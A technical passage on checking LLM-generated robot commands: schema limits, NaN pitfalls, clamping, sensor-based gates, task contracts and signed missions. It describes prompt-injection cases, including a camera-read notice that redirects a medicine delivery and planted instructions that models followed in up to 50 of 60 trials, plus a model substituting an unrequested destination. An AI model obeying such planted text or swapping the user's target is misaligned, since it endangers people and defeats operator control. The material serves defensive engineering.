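Most developers use a large model through its provider's API, and providers differ on whether a schema can set numeric limits. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *structured outputs* lists `minimum` and `maximum` as supported, except on fine-tuned models. Google's *Structured outputs* lists them as supported for structured answers from its Gemini models, and treats function calls as a separate feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numeric limits as unsupported for both answers and tool calls. AWS's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies, also lists them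 as unsupported.

A developer who sends the `drive` schema directly to Anthropic with strict checking turned on gets an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by moving the limits from the schema into the field's description. The model can read `{maximum: 0.3}` there, but nothing stops it from generating 1.5. Only some of the libraries then check the finished output against the original limits.

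To fix that error, the developer should send the provider a reduced copy of the schema without the two limits and keep the full schema in the validation layer. If the developer instead deletes the limits from a file that the validation layer also loads, the validation layer will no longer enforce the robot's speed limit.

A schema can also enforce the limit during generation by using `enum`, a list of permitted values. Anthropic and AWS both support `enum`, and the values can be numbers. If the list contains six speeds, from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, the model cannot output 1.5, but it also cannot output any speed between the listed ones.

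Even with a provider that supports every keyword in the schema, the receiver has to check again:

- A model that refuses a request for safety reasons may return a refusal message that does not fit the schema, as both OpenAI and Anthropic warn.
- A response that reaches its length limit can stop in the middle of a field. If a lenient parser repairs the broken JSON, a speed of 0.15 can arrive as 0.1.
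- Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of text values from a list. A developer should not have one destination called "Dock" and another called "dock".
- Requests may also come from a saved script, a test program or another provider's model, none of which went through the same masking.

An engine can also accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues ran six engines on schemas from a collection of about 10,000, and counted separately the schemas each engine accepted and those its output complied with. The best engine handled twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial engines handled few but were reliable on those they accepted. These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since, but a successful request alone still doesn't show whether the engine enforced the maximum. Google tells developers to validate values in their own application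 anyway.

### Wrong values of the right type

Someone asks the robot to back up by a foot, about 0.30 m. If the model writes -1.0, the distance in feet, instead of -0.30, the request is still valid and the robot reverses more than three times too far. The range check catches a unit error only if the wrong unit puts the number outside the range, as when a request for 30 cm arrives as 30. Narrower ranges therefore catch more unit errors, and units in the field names prevent some, but neither shows that the model converted the distance correctly.

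A wrong sign always passes the check because the allowed range for distance is symmetrical around zero. If the model writes -0.3 instead of 0.3, the robot backs away from the table and could hit the person who gave the order. Replacing the sign with a `direction` field that accepts "forward" or "backward" makes the error easier to spot in a log, but the model can still choose the wrong word.

The sign of a value sometimes depends on the point of view. A person facing the robot may say "forward" and mean the direction they are facing, which is backward for the robot. Coordinates are ambiguous in the same way, since the point (1, 0) may be one metre in front of the robot or at a fixed place on a map. A name such as `x_map_m` identifies the coordinate frame.

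An optional field with a default lets a command run with a value the model didn't choose. If `speed_mps` were optional with a default of 0.30, a command that omitted it would run at top speed. JSON Schema has a `default` keyword, but it only documents the value. Validators generally don't fill it in, so the validation layer might assume 0.10 for a missing speed while the motion program uses 0.30. OpenAI requires every field to be present. Anthropic suggests making a field required and having the model write the default value explicitly, although its reason is to keep the grammar small.

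A request can also contain the same field twice, for example `"speed_mps": 0.15` followed by `"speed_mps": 1.5`. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, advises against this but does not forbid it. The standard parsers in Python and JavaScript keep the last value, while some other parsers keep the first or report an error. If the validation layer keeps the first and the motion program keeps the last, the layer approves 0.15 m/s and the robot attempts 1.5 m/s. The schema cannot prevent this, because the parser has usually discarded one of the values before the validator receives the data. The validation layer can prevent it by parsing the text once, rejecting duplicates during parsing, and passing on the checked numbers instead of the original text.

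### NaN and the direction of a comparison

NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. It can reach the robot when a program, perhaps one the model wrote, calculates a speed from a faulty sensor reading. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false: NaN is not greater than 0.30, and it is not less than or equal to 0.30 either. So two range checks that seem equivalent give opposite results:

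```python
# Refuses 1.5 but lets NaN through
if speed < 0.05 or speed > 0.30:
    refuse()

# Refuses both
if not (0.05 <= speed <= 0.30):
    refuse()
```

In the first version, both comparisons are false for NaN, so the program never calls `refuse()`. In the second, the condition in brackets is false for NaN, so `not` makes it true and the program calls `refuse()`. The safe form specifies what to accept and refuses everything else, as an allowlist does.

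The JSON standard has no way to write NaN, and JavaScript's `JSON.parse` and Go's standard parser reject it. Python's `json` module reads and writes it by default, so two Python programs can pass NaN to each other without an error. JavaScript writes NaN as `null`, which fails validation if the schema requires a number.

A schema validator may not catch NaN. The Python library `jsonschema`, which Chavan used to check results, as did Geng and colleagues, tests whether a number is below the minimum or above the maximum, as in the first version above. With Python's standard parser and this library, a speed of NaN therefore passes the `drive` schema. The developer can tell the parser to reject NaN, or add a check that every number is finite.

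The effect of a NaN value then depends on the motion program. If the program drives the robot until the distance travelled is at least the distance requested, a requested distance of NaN makes that comparison always false, so the robot keeps going until something else stops it.

### Refusing or clamping

A validation layer that receives a speed of 1.5 can refuse the request or clamp the speed, which means replacing it with the nearest limit, here 0.30. Clamping keeps the robot working without waiting for the model to try again, though the robot approaches more slowly than the person asked. This is often reasonable for a speed that is too high, especially when another program sends new speeds many times a second and a refusal would make the robot jerk.

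With clamping, however, the robot carries out a command the model did not issue. Clamping also turns errors the layer has caught into movements. The request for 30 cm that arrived as 30 is clamped to 1.0 m, more than three times the intended distance. The effect is worse at the lower limit, where clamping raises a speed of 0 to 0.05, so a robot that was supposed to stay still starts moving.

The result of clamping NaN can depend on the order of the arguments. In Python, if `speed` is NaN, `max(0.05, min(0.30, speed))` returns 0.30, the highest speed allowed, while `max(0.05, min(speed, 0.30))` returns 0.05.

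A sensible rule for the invented robot is to clamp speeds that are too high and refuse all other invalid commands. Clamping a distance is riskier because the model's next command depends on where the robot is. If a command specifies 3 m and the robot stops after 1 m, the next command may be based on a position the robot never reached. Whenever the layer clamps a value, it should return the value it used.

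An error message such as "Invalid request" doesn't show the model how to correct a refused command. A useful message includes the field, the value received, the permitted range with its unit, and whether the robot moved: "`speed_mps` was 1.5. Allowed: 0.05 to 0.30 m/s. The robot did not move." Without the last sentence, the model may send a command to reverse a movement that never happened. The message should also make clear when no correction can help, for example because the robot has no command for turning.

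The software should cap retries because they take time and because a model that keeps adjusting a refused number may reach one that passes but has nothing to do with the task. After the software refuses 30, for example, the model might try 1.0 because that is the largest value allowed, and the robot would travel a metre instead of 30 cm. The software could stop after three refusals in a row and ask a person. It should count every refusal, even when the number changes, because otherwise a slightly different number would restart the count.

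### Closed vocabularies

Many of these problems disappear if commands have no numbers. In OCW's *Lab 9*, an exercise from a university course in Bucharest, students connect a language model to Pupper, a small four-legged robot. The model may answer only with `MOVE_FORWARD`, `MOVE_BACKWARD`, `TURN_LEFT`, `TURN_RIGHT`, `SIT`, `STAND`, `WAVE` or `STOP`. The function `sanitize_commands()` checks the answer before anything reaches the robot. In the simulator, `MOVE_FORWARD` always sets the speed to 0.20 m/s. The model therefore cannot get a unit or a sign wrong, but it also cannot specify a small step.

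One of the lab's test sentences is "Run into the wall", which should produce `STOP`. The instructions say the pipeline rejects this command as unsafe and converts it, but in their own example the model has already answered `STOP` before the check begins. The function receives only the model's answer, not the student's sentence. If the model had answered `MOVE_FORWARD`, a check against the list of eight commands would have accepted it.

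The care-home robot in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) has five actions: follow a person, navigate to a place, alert staff, retrieve an item and stop. The destination must be one of seven places on the robot's map, such as the nurse station. The prompt has no such list for items, and the later check against the surroundings determines whether a requested item exists. When the model makes an invalid call, the software blocks it and the robot asks the person a clarifying question. This suits a conversation better than an error message, and the person can supply information that the model lacks.

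Liu, Vu and Liu gave a robot in a simulated facility nine spoken instructions, ten times each. The robot succeeded in 84 of the 90 trials with a language model and in 44 with a program that looked for keywords. The model's advantage came entirely from indirect requests and changes of mind. On three direct instructions, such as "Take me to the restroom", the keyword program succeeded in all 30 trials and the model in 29. On three indirect ones, such as "I feel dizzy", the model succeeded in 28 and the keyword program in none.

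Liu, Vu and Liu trace the model's few remaining errors to ambiguous phrasing, which led it to choose plausible but wrong actions. Checks of form don't catch such errors. If a resident says "I feel dizzy" and the model chooses to fetch a glass of water instead of alerting a nurse, the action is on the list and the request is well formed.

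## Checking a command against the robot's state and surroundings

The call for 0.3 m at 0.15 m/s passes the schema whether the floor ahead is empty or a table leg stands 0.25 m in front of the robot. To tell the two cases apart, the validation layer needs information that the request does not contain, such as sensor readings, a list of known objects and the robot's current activity. This information can be wrong. *GAVEL* (2026), a system that checks and repairs robot plans, therefore distinguishes the physical state, which is hidden from the robot, from the robot's believed state. A validation layer can compare a command only with the believed state.

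### A distance rule for driving

Zhang and colleagues use one of the simplest checks of this kind. Their robot has the commands Move, Turn and Stop, and a lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 360 directions. Before a Move over a distance d, the software requires:

l(θ) − |d| ≥ s, for every angle θ from −r to r

Here l(θ) is the measured distance at an angle θ from the robot's heading, r sets the width of the sector the software examines, and s is the gap that must remain after the movement. With s = 0.15 m, the invented robot could drive 0.3 m only if every reading in the sector was at least 0.45 m. A table leg at 0.25 m would make the left side of the rule −0.05 m, so the layer would refuse the command.

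After a refusal, the software reports the failure to the model and prompts it again, up to three times, then ends the mission. With these protections running under attack, each response took 6.6 to 7.1 seconds. The published algorithm reuses the same sensor inputs for every retry, so by the third retry the scan could be about 20 seconds old, even in rooms where other robots are moving. Taking a new scan before each check would add very little to that delay.

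A fixed sector also does not match the floor the robot will cover. Suppose the invented robot is 0.4 m wide, and a chair leg stands 0.2 m ahead of its lidar and 0.15 m to the left. The robot would hit the leg, but the leg is 37° off its heading, so a sector with r = 30° misses it. A sector with r = 90° catches it, but then the robot can no longer drive 0.3 m alongside a wall 0.3 m away. A better check tests the strip of floor the robot's body will sweep over.

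The rule ignores the sign of the distance and measures angles from the heading, so for `drive` with -0.3 m it would check the floor in front of the robot while the robot drove backwards. The sector has to face the direction of travel, and a sensor has to cover it. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), vision-language models control a body through a list of skills, and the software checks walking forward but not stepping back, because the camera cannot see behind the body. Near people, it would be safer to refuse a movement into an area that no sensor covers.

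Zhang and colleagues treat Turn as inherently safe because the robot stays where it is. This is reasonable for a round robot that turns on the spot, but a long robot, or one carrying a tray, swings its corners into the space beside it.

In tests of the whole system with GPT-4o, the robot had 100 seconds to find a red can in a simulated room and drive to it. Half of the instructions contained an attack, such as an order to drive forward until the robot crashed. In the room with stationary obstacles, the unprotected system failed completely under attack, while the protected one avoided the obstacles and completed tasks.

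The paper's headline improvement of 325% is harder to interpret because it averages relative changes in measures as different as the amount of text processed and the share of attacks detected. In the room with moving obstacles, that share rose from 2% to 44%, which counts as an improvement of 2,100%. Unlike the unprotected system, the protected system also had a security warning in its prompt and a memory of earlier steps, so the results don't show how many collisions the distance rule prevented.

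### References and preconditions

When a command names an object or a place, the validation layer needs to check that the name refers to something. For `go_to("charging dock")`, the layer can look the name up in a list of places on the map. A cup can move, so the layer needs to look it up in a list that the camera software keeps up to date.

The command's preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can work, also have to hold. For `drive`, these might be that the robot is unplugged from its charger, has no other movement in progress and has enough charge. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote such rules for a simulated household robot:

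- To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and its hand must be empty.
- To put something down at a place, it must be holding something and have arrived there.
- To put something into a container, the container must be open.

The rules are about 250 lines of Python and take 0.008 milliseconds to check a plan on a small onboard computer. Across four models and 38 tasks, they blocked 206 actions. For a planner with no other structure, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. More structured planners produced plans that broke fewer rules, so their gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

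The rules did not stop the models from naming absent objects. In a harder set of tasks, about half of the steps named something that was not in view, a share similar to a rival planner's. Refusing all such steps in advance would be too strict, because a potato in a closed fridge is out of view but still there. The layer can require the potato to be visible only after the robot has opened the door, so it has to repeat the check just before the step that uses the potato.

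Rules like these also depend on knowing what earlier actions achieved. Bui and colleagues' checker infers the state by applying each step's expected effect in turn. If the robot drops a cup and no sensor reports it, the checker still records the cup as held and approves the next command to put it down. The published code of *EvoPlan* (2026) has a similar gap. It checks an action's preconditions, plans a route, checks the route's clearance and dispatches it. It then records the action's expected effects as facts without measuring them.

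In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ignore the motion controller's report that an action is complete and measure its effects. After their simulated rover tries to pick something up, the software checks how far the gripper closed, whether it rose by at least 5 cm and how the camera image moved. It marks each expected effect as verified, refuted or unverified, and records unverified effects as "unknown", even if the record previously held a definite value. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) similarly logs the model's proposal, the command issued and the observed outcome separately, because an executable command may still achieve nothing.

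When a measurement contradicts the record, the remaining steps of a plan may no longer make sense. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ActionReasoning 2.0, a system that discards the rest of its plan after a failed check and replans from the updated scene, keeping the progress it has already verified.

### Values that appear during the mission

Some facts are not yet known when the model writes its plan, such as the victim's position in the drone-and-rover missions of Liu and colleagues. Their plan therefore contained a reference, `navigate_to(target="victim")`. Immediately before dispatch, the gate looked up the position the drone had published and refused the step if the position was missing or not a finite number. This handled two of the planted faults, a position corrupted to NaN and a search that found no one. It also kept the model from supplying its own coordinates,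 which it had done when the experimenters ran the corrupted position without a gate.

On the invented robot, by contrast, the model puts a number into every `drive` call. By the time the call arrives, the image the model based that number on may be several seconds old. With a command such as `approach(object, gap_m)`, the model would choose only the object and the gap to leave, and other software would calculate the distance at dispatch from the latest lidar scan.

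A looked-up value can be finite but too old to use. If the drone saw the victim ten minutes ago, the victim may have moved, so the value needs a timestamp and the gate should reject values over a maximum age. The gate should also pass the value it checked to the motion program. If the motion program fetches a new reading instead, the robot acts on an unchecked value. The surroundings can still change after dispatch, and only limits enforced during the movement can handle that.

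### Rules in the prompt and rules outside it

Systems often combine a gate with a well-informed prompt, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved safety. Liu and colleagues separated their effects by testing four conditions with the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Their 20 scenarios included eight planted faults: four unavailable robots, two destinations outside the permitted area, one missing position and one corrupted position.

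| What the model was told | Gate | Steps that matched a real skill | Wrong dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | No | 51% | 53% |
| Skills and permitted area | No | 96% | 23% |
| Skills, area and workflow rules | No | 96% | 23% |
| Skills, area and workflow rules | Yes | 96% | 0% |

The list of skills more than halved the wrong dispatches, mainly because the model stopped inventing skills. Adding the workflow rules, such as searching before sending the rover, did not reduce them further. A better plan could hardly have avoided the remaining faults. For example, when a person requested a destination outside the permitted area, the model copied it correctly. Without the gate, the rover kept driving towards such a destination until the mission's 300-second limit. Two of the eight faulty steps caused no movement, but only because the navigation software happened to reject the malformed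 goals.

The gate checked each step against the skill list, the arguments, the workflow order, the robot's state and any value due at that moment. It read its rules from the same files that produced the prompt text, so the rules given to the model could not differ from those the gate enforced. It blocked none of the 12 fault-free missions.

A language model can write a different plan each time, so the gated runs might have had better plans. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues used a second set of 20 scenarios, with software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They generated one plan per scenario and ran it with and without the gate. Without the gate, 9 of 35 steps were wrong dispatches, and with it there were none. This isolates the gate's effect, but the result is nearly inevitable when the planted faults are of the kinds the gate was written to catch. It mainly confirms that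 the gate worked as designed and that no step bypassed it.

More surprisingly, giving the model more information changed the errors it made. In the helipad test, the model with the fullest prompt chose an existing drop-off point that nobody had asked for. The list of valid places had in effect given it what it needed to write a plan that would pass. Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution, and they added a rule that the plan may not replace a destination or object the user specified with another from the list.

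To enforce that rule, the gate needs a record of the original request that does not depend on the plan. If the model that writes the plan also reads the request and fills in a field called `requested_destination`, it can write "drop-off point" in both places, and the gate will find no mismatch. An on-screen menu avoids this problem because the person selects the destination directly. Signed task limits, part of the check of the authorised task, extend this idea.

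The gate does not cover what happens inside an approved skill, such as a failed grasp. Liu and colleagues ran the system on the real humanoid and four-legged robot for only two demonstrations, so the percentages come from simulation and stand-ins.

### Planning the whole motion before starting it

An arm needs a more elaborate check than a wheeled robot, because its elbow can hit something even when its hand follows a clear path. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang put a motion planner behind the command schema of a real arm that pours water, coffee beans and eggs between containers.

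In one system, the `pour` command takes a target object, a tilt angle and a duration. The validator first checks that these fields are present and have the right types, then that the angle and duration are within bounds. Finally, it checks that the target is among the objects currently in the camera software's scene, so a call to pour into `cup_B` fails if the scene has no `cup_B`.

The printed definition is looser than this description. It sets a maximum angle but requires only that the duration be positive, so it would allow a duration of three hours or one millisecond. The real system may well reject such values, since the text mentions predefined bounds on duration and the pouring motion has limits on turning speed and on how long each tilt lasts. However, a schema copied from the formula alone would accept them.

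If an instruction is ambiguous, for example because two cups are visible, the model can look at the scene or ask the person, but it has no access to commands that move the arm. If the ambiguity remains, the task stops. Otherwise the system follows a fixed sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting back, and each accepted command goes through these steps:

1. A detector finds the objects in the camera image, and a depth sensor supplies their distances.
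2. The software places a simple cylinder in a 3D model of the workspace for each object.
3. The motion planner generates possible grasps and discards those the arm cannot reach.
4. It joins the stages of the movement, such as approach, grasp, lift and retreat, and tries another candidate if two stages do not connect.
5. It replays the complete motion in the 3D model and checks that it is continuous, reachable and free of collisions.
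6. Only then does the arm receive the motion. If a check fails, the model receives a structured error such as `TargetUnreachable`.

Hong, Wei and Zhang ran each task ten times on the real arm. They compared the full system with a script that followed a fixed sequence of steps, and with a version in which the model chose the order. They also removed two recovery mechanisms, one at a time: a return to a known safe pose between risky stages, and retries after a failed plan. The table gives successes out of ten.

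| Task | Full system | Script | Model chooses the order | No safe pose | No retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Several sources | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Several materials | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Cluttered scene | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total out of 40 | 29 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The script's lead of one success in ten trials on the easiest task is too small to show that it was better there. The gap in the cluttered scene, where the script succeeded once and the full system six times, is more informative.

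Retries made the largest difference, with the full system succeeding almost three times as often as the version without them. Many of the failures were temporary, as when the planner could not reach one grasp but could reach another, so a check that only rejects commands can leave a robot nearly unusable.

None of these comparisons measures the effect of validation. The versions without safe poses, retries or a fixed order all kept the schema and collision checks, and the script used the same motion planner. The trials show that a validated system can be useful, but not how many bad commands or collisions the checks prevented.

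### Guards, invariants and abort conditions

Some conditions have to hold throughout a task, or depend on who is nearby. In Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a system called SafeGate writes such conditions into a contract for each task. The contract has three parts, illustrated here for the invented robot:

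| Part | When the monitor checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Before an action of a certain type | Before `drive`, the latest scan is under 0.2 seconds old and shows a clear path |
| Invariant | After every action | The robot is inside the marked area |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A floor sensor reports a drop |

SafeGate first checks the contract against a simulated run of the plan, updating positions, open doors and held objects at each step. It checks the contract again during execution. On any violation, the monitor halts the robot and rejects all later actions, so the model cannot override the halt, even to back the robot away from whatever caused the violation. The checks run only between actions. A `drive` call of 1 m at 0.05 m/s lasts 20 seconds, and a person could walk into the robot's path during the call without triggering the contract.

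The process that produces the contract is only partly deterministic. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person served. Other software matches each hazard to a human-written template, which supplies the guards, invariants and abort conditions. Fixed rules then reject the task if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, defer it if critical information or a suitable template is missing, and otherwise authorise it.

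That last rule is the system's weak point, because if the language model overlooks a hazard, the rules have nothing to reject and the contract has no condition for it. An ordinary allowlist instead rejects any command that isn't on the list.

Obi and colleagues tested the process up to the decision on 230 written tasks. SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe tasks and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe tasks. GPT-4o on its own, asked for a direct judgement, also authorised no unsafe tasks, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. A gate that refused every task would also authorise no unsafe ones, so that result is informative only alongside the share of safe tasks authorised.

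SafeGate did less well at identifying when to ask, deferring on 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues say it resolved others through structured reasoning but accept that its handling of ambiguity needs more work. For the contracts, they report only qualitative results from a real robot, so the evidence for the guards, invariants and abort conditions is much weaker than for the initial decision.

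### How much a perfect score proves

Liu and colleagues' gate blocked 8 of 8 faults, and SafeGate authorised 0 of 100 unsafe tasks. SafeGate's result is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate because it comes from more tests.

Suppose a check fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to keep every value of p for which this chance is at least 5%, so the upper bound is the solution of:

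(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 100 cases the bound is about 3%, so SafeGate's result is compatible with one unsafe task in 33 getting through. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

With only eight cases, the shortcut is rough. It puts the upper limit on the gate's miss rate at 37.5%, while the exact calculation gives 31%. Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 68 to 100% for their gate's success rate, using a slightly different method. A gate that misses nearly a third of faults might also catch all eight with some luck.

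Even this may be too optimistic, because four of the eight faults were unavailable robots, and a gate that reads the availability flag correctly once will probably do so every time. If each of the four kinds of fault counts as one independent case, the same method gives an interval of 51 to 100%.

Repetition adds especially little when the check is deterministic. A tester could send the invented robot a million speeds between 0.31 and 1.5 m/s, and the layer would refuse them all by the same comparison, but the tester would not discover that NaN passes. Tests are more useful when they vary the conditions that could defeat the check, such as missing values, old scans, objects at the edge of the camera's view, or two commands that arrive at once.

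The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If the experimenters chose the faults themselves, the sample reflects the problems they thought of, and the calculation does not measure how common other problems are.

Huang and colleagues ran many more trials, and their system carried out no hazardous action in 21,000 simulations. For that many independent trials, the upper bound on the rate of hazardous actions is about one in 7,000. But every observation in these trials was correct, and they had already proved that the system cannot take an irreversible action on a false precondition if its observations are correct and nothing changes between the last reading and dispatch. The trials are therefore a good test of whether the software implements the proof, but they do not test the sensors.

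### When the recorded scene is wrong

In a separate task, moving fruit into a bowl, Hong, Wei and Zhang's arm succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it had a collision as it approached the fruit, despite all its checks. The fruit was near the edge of the camera's view and the software misjudged its position, so the planner chose a motion that was free of collisions in the 3D model but not in the real workspace. Across their experiments, position errors grew when objects were crowded together or partly hidden, which is when a collision check is most needed.

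In the distance rule, the gap s protects against lidar overestimates of up to s. Suppose s = 0.15 m and the lidar reads 0.45 m, so a movement of 0.3 m just passes. The robot will stop 5 cm short of the obstacle if it is really at 0.35 m, but will hit it if it is at 0.25 m.

Developers can do the same for an arm by enlarging the obstacles in the 3D model. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) widens the outline of each object that the arm should avoid by a margin that depends on the gripper and the task, then adds the result to the planner's scene. These margins reduce the space the arm can use. If two cups stand 8 cm apart and each outline grows by 3 cm, the gap in the planner's scene is only 2 cm, and the planner rejects motions that would have been safe.

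A margin does not help with an object that is missing from the scene. A lidar that scans in a single horizontal plane can detect a table's legs but miss its top, and many lidars detect glass poorly, along with objects behind it. The scene then shows free space where the sensor has no readings. A check can block movement into that space by accepting a command only if the space is known to be free. A rule that refuses a command only if an obstacle is present would allow the movement, just as a badly written range check allows NaN.

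But requiring certainty before every action is slow. Huang and colleagues' rover needs about 6 seconds to read an object's label, over 150 seconds to identify something it is already holding, and about 5 minutes to get permission from Earth. They therefore treat actions differently depending on whether the robot can undo them. A reversible action may go ahead unless a precondition is known to be false. An irreversible one, such as pulling a module out of a unit that is still powered, must wait until every precondition has been verified.

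In the trials, a rule that always acted on assumptions took a hazardous action 7% of the time. A rule that verified the preconditions of every action was safe but slow, and its median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission. For the rule that combined the two approaches, the median was 1.10 times as long as the fastest.

A wheeled robot can usually reverse a movement by driving back the way it came, but it cannot undo a fall down a staircase or an injury to someone's foot. The validation layer should therefore treat `drive` as reversible only where the robot already knows that there is floor under the whole path and nobody nearby. Elsewhere, the layer should refuse the command until a sensor has confirmed both.

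A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. When the model judges the distance to a table from a camera image and the validation layer relies on the same image, one error can lead the model to issue a bad command and the layer to approve it. A lidar or a bumper does not share the camera's errors. Developers can test how much the layer depends on each source by corrupting the record. They can shift a table by 5, 10 and 20 cm, delete a chair, or delay the scan by a few seconds, and note when the layer first approves a movement that would cause a collision.

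## Checking that a command belongs to the authorised task

A command can pass checks on its form and the physical surroundings and still do something the operator did not ask for. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot whose operator asks it to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an update and plans a route to Station 103. The route is free of obstacles and within every speed limit, so it passes a physical safety check, and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong place. Whether the notice is malicious, out of date or correct, it does not come from someone entitled to redirect the package.

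### Safety and authorisation as separate tests

A command is safe if carrying it out now would break none of the physical limits the developer has set, such as a minimum distance from people. It is authorised if someone entitled to give orders has permitted it for this robot at this time. Chepuri and Srivastava write the two conditions for an action a, in state s and at time t, as:

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π(s, t)

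S is the safety test, and Π is the set of actions that the current mission permits in a given state at a given time. The robot may act only if the action passes S and belongs to Π.

The delivery to Station 103 passes the safety test but fails the authorisation test. A command can also be authorised but unsafe, such as one telling the invented robot to drive 0.3 m towards the table when a table leg is 0.25 m ahead.

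The two tests need different information. Sensors can show that a corridor is empty, but not where the operator wanted the package to go. That information has to come from a record of the request that the model cannot change.

### How a signed mission works

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava presented in September 2026, keeps such a record. The model can propose any action but cannot authorise any.

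Software first turns the operator's request into a structured mission. For the invented robot, the mission might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission number and version | 118, version 1 |
| Robot | This robot's identity number |
| Issuer | The person beside the table |
| Request in words | "Move a little closer to the table" |
| Permitted actions | `drive` |
| Objects and regions | The table, and the floor between it and the robot |
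| Numeric limits | 0.5 m in total, at most 0.20 m/s |
| Conditions on the robot's state | Unplugged from its charger |
| Expiry | Two minutes after signing |
| Nonce | A random number that no other mission uses |
| Approvals needed | One person |

The operator checks the mission and signs it. A digital signature is a number computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If a program later changes 0.5 m to 5 m in the mission, the signature no longer matches.

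The next step converts the model's output into a standard form, because one model may write a JSON tool call, another Python code and a third plain sentences. Each proposed action becomes a record with an action type, an object, a start, a destination, numeric values and a tool. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the action or asks for clarification. It must not replace an unknown object with the nearest known one, because that would repeat the destination substitutions in the helipad test.

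Every value also carries a source label that records where it came from, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a retrieved document or the model itself. For each field, the policy lists the sources that may set it. A trusted position sensor can update the robot's location. The planner can use text seen by the camera to learn that a door is closed, but not to set the destination.

Labels are hard to maintain once a value has passed through a language model. If the model outputs "103", the output does not show whether the number came from the operator or the notice. In the trials, the test software assigned the labels without relying on the model's own account. Comparing the proposed destination with the signed one avoids the difficulty, because 103 differs from 101 wherever it came from. Labels matter more when the operator has signed a mission that allows either station. The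 comparison then accepts both, and a planted notice can determine which one the model chooses unless the software can check where the value came from.

If Station 101 really is closed, the operator signs a second version of the mission with the new destination, and the first version stops being valid.

A signature stays valid after a mission ends, so someone could resend yesterday's signed mission and it would still match. To prevent this, which is called a replay, the gate refuses expired missions and any listed in a register of missions that the robot has completed or the operator has revoked. The register has to survive a crash, since restoring an old backup could make a finished mission active again. The gate also checks that the robot's identity matches the one in the mission. Otherwise, permission for a small delivery robot to move an object might also work on an industrial arm that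 accepts the same command.

Finally, an authorisation gate and an independent safety gate each check the action, and the software dispatches it only if both accept it. A crashed gate must count as a refusal. Stopping a robot should not require a valid signature, and Chepuri and Srivastava exempt a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, under a separate policy.

### The trials of AuthGuard-R

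Chepuri and Srivastava gave two language models authorised missions along with planted instructions to deviate from them. Some of these instructions had fixed wording, while an attacking model adapted others to the target model's earlier answers.

| Model | Planted instructions | Model followed them | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adapted | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
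| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adapted | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

In 109 of the 240 trials the model proposed an unauthorised action, and the gate refused all 109. The models failed unevenly, which the averages don't show. With fixed wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed the destination, but it accepted a substituted object in all ten trials of that kind. Testing only destinations would therefore have made the model seem resistant.

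In a preliminary evaluation, Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate on descriptions of actions, with no ROS 2 system or simulator in the loop. The 109 cases repeat a few situations, so they are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions tested, but seven is too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

In an early run with Claude, the operator intended the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not contain that condition. The gate accepted an unwarranted return because the mission permitted it. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

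### Commands that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the model responds to "move a little closer" with twenty calls of `drive(1.0, 0.30)`. Each call passes the schema, and the floor is clear each time. If the mission only lists `drive` as permitted, every call is also authorised, and the robot drives 20 m in 67 seconds.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call it a cumulative failure when a request looks acceptable on its own but earlier steps make it a violation. In their example, a user asks a software agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so checking the request alone would find no problem. Only the file's history shows that sending it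 would break the user's restriction.

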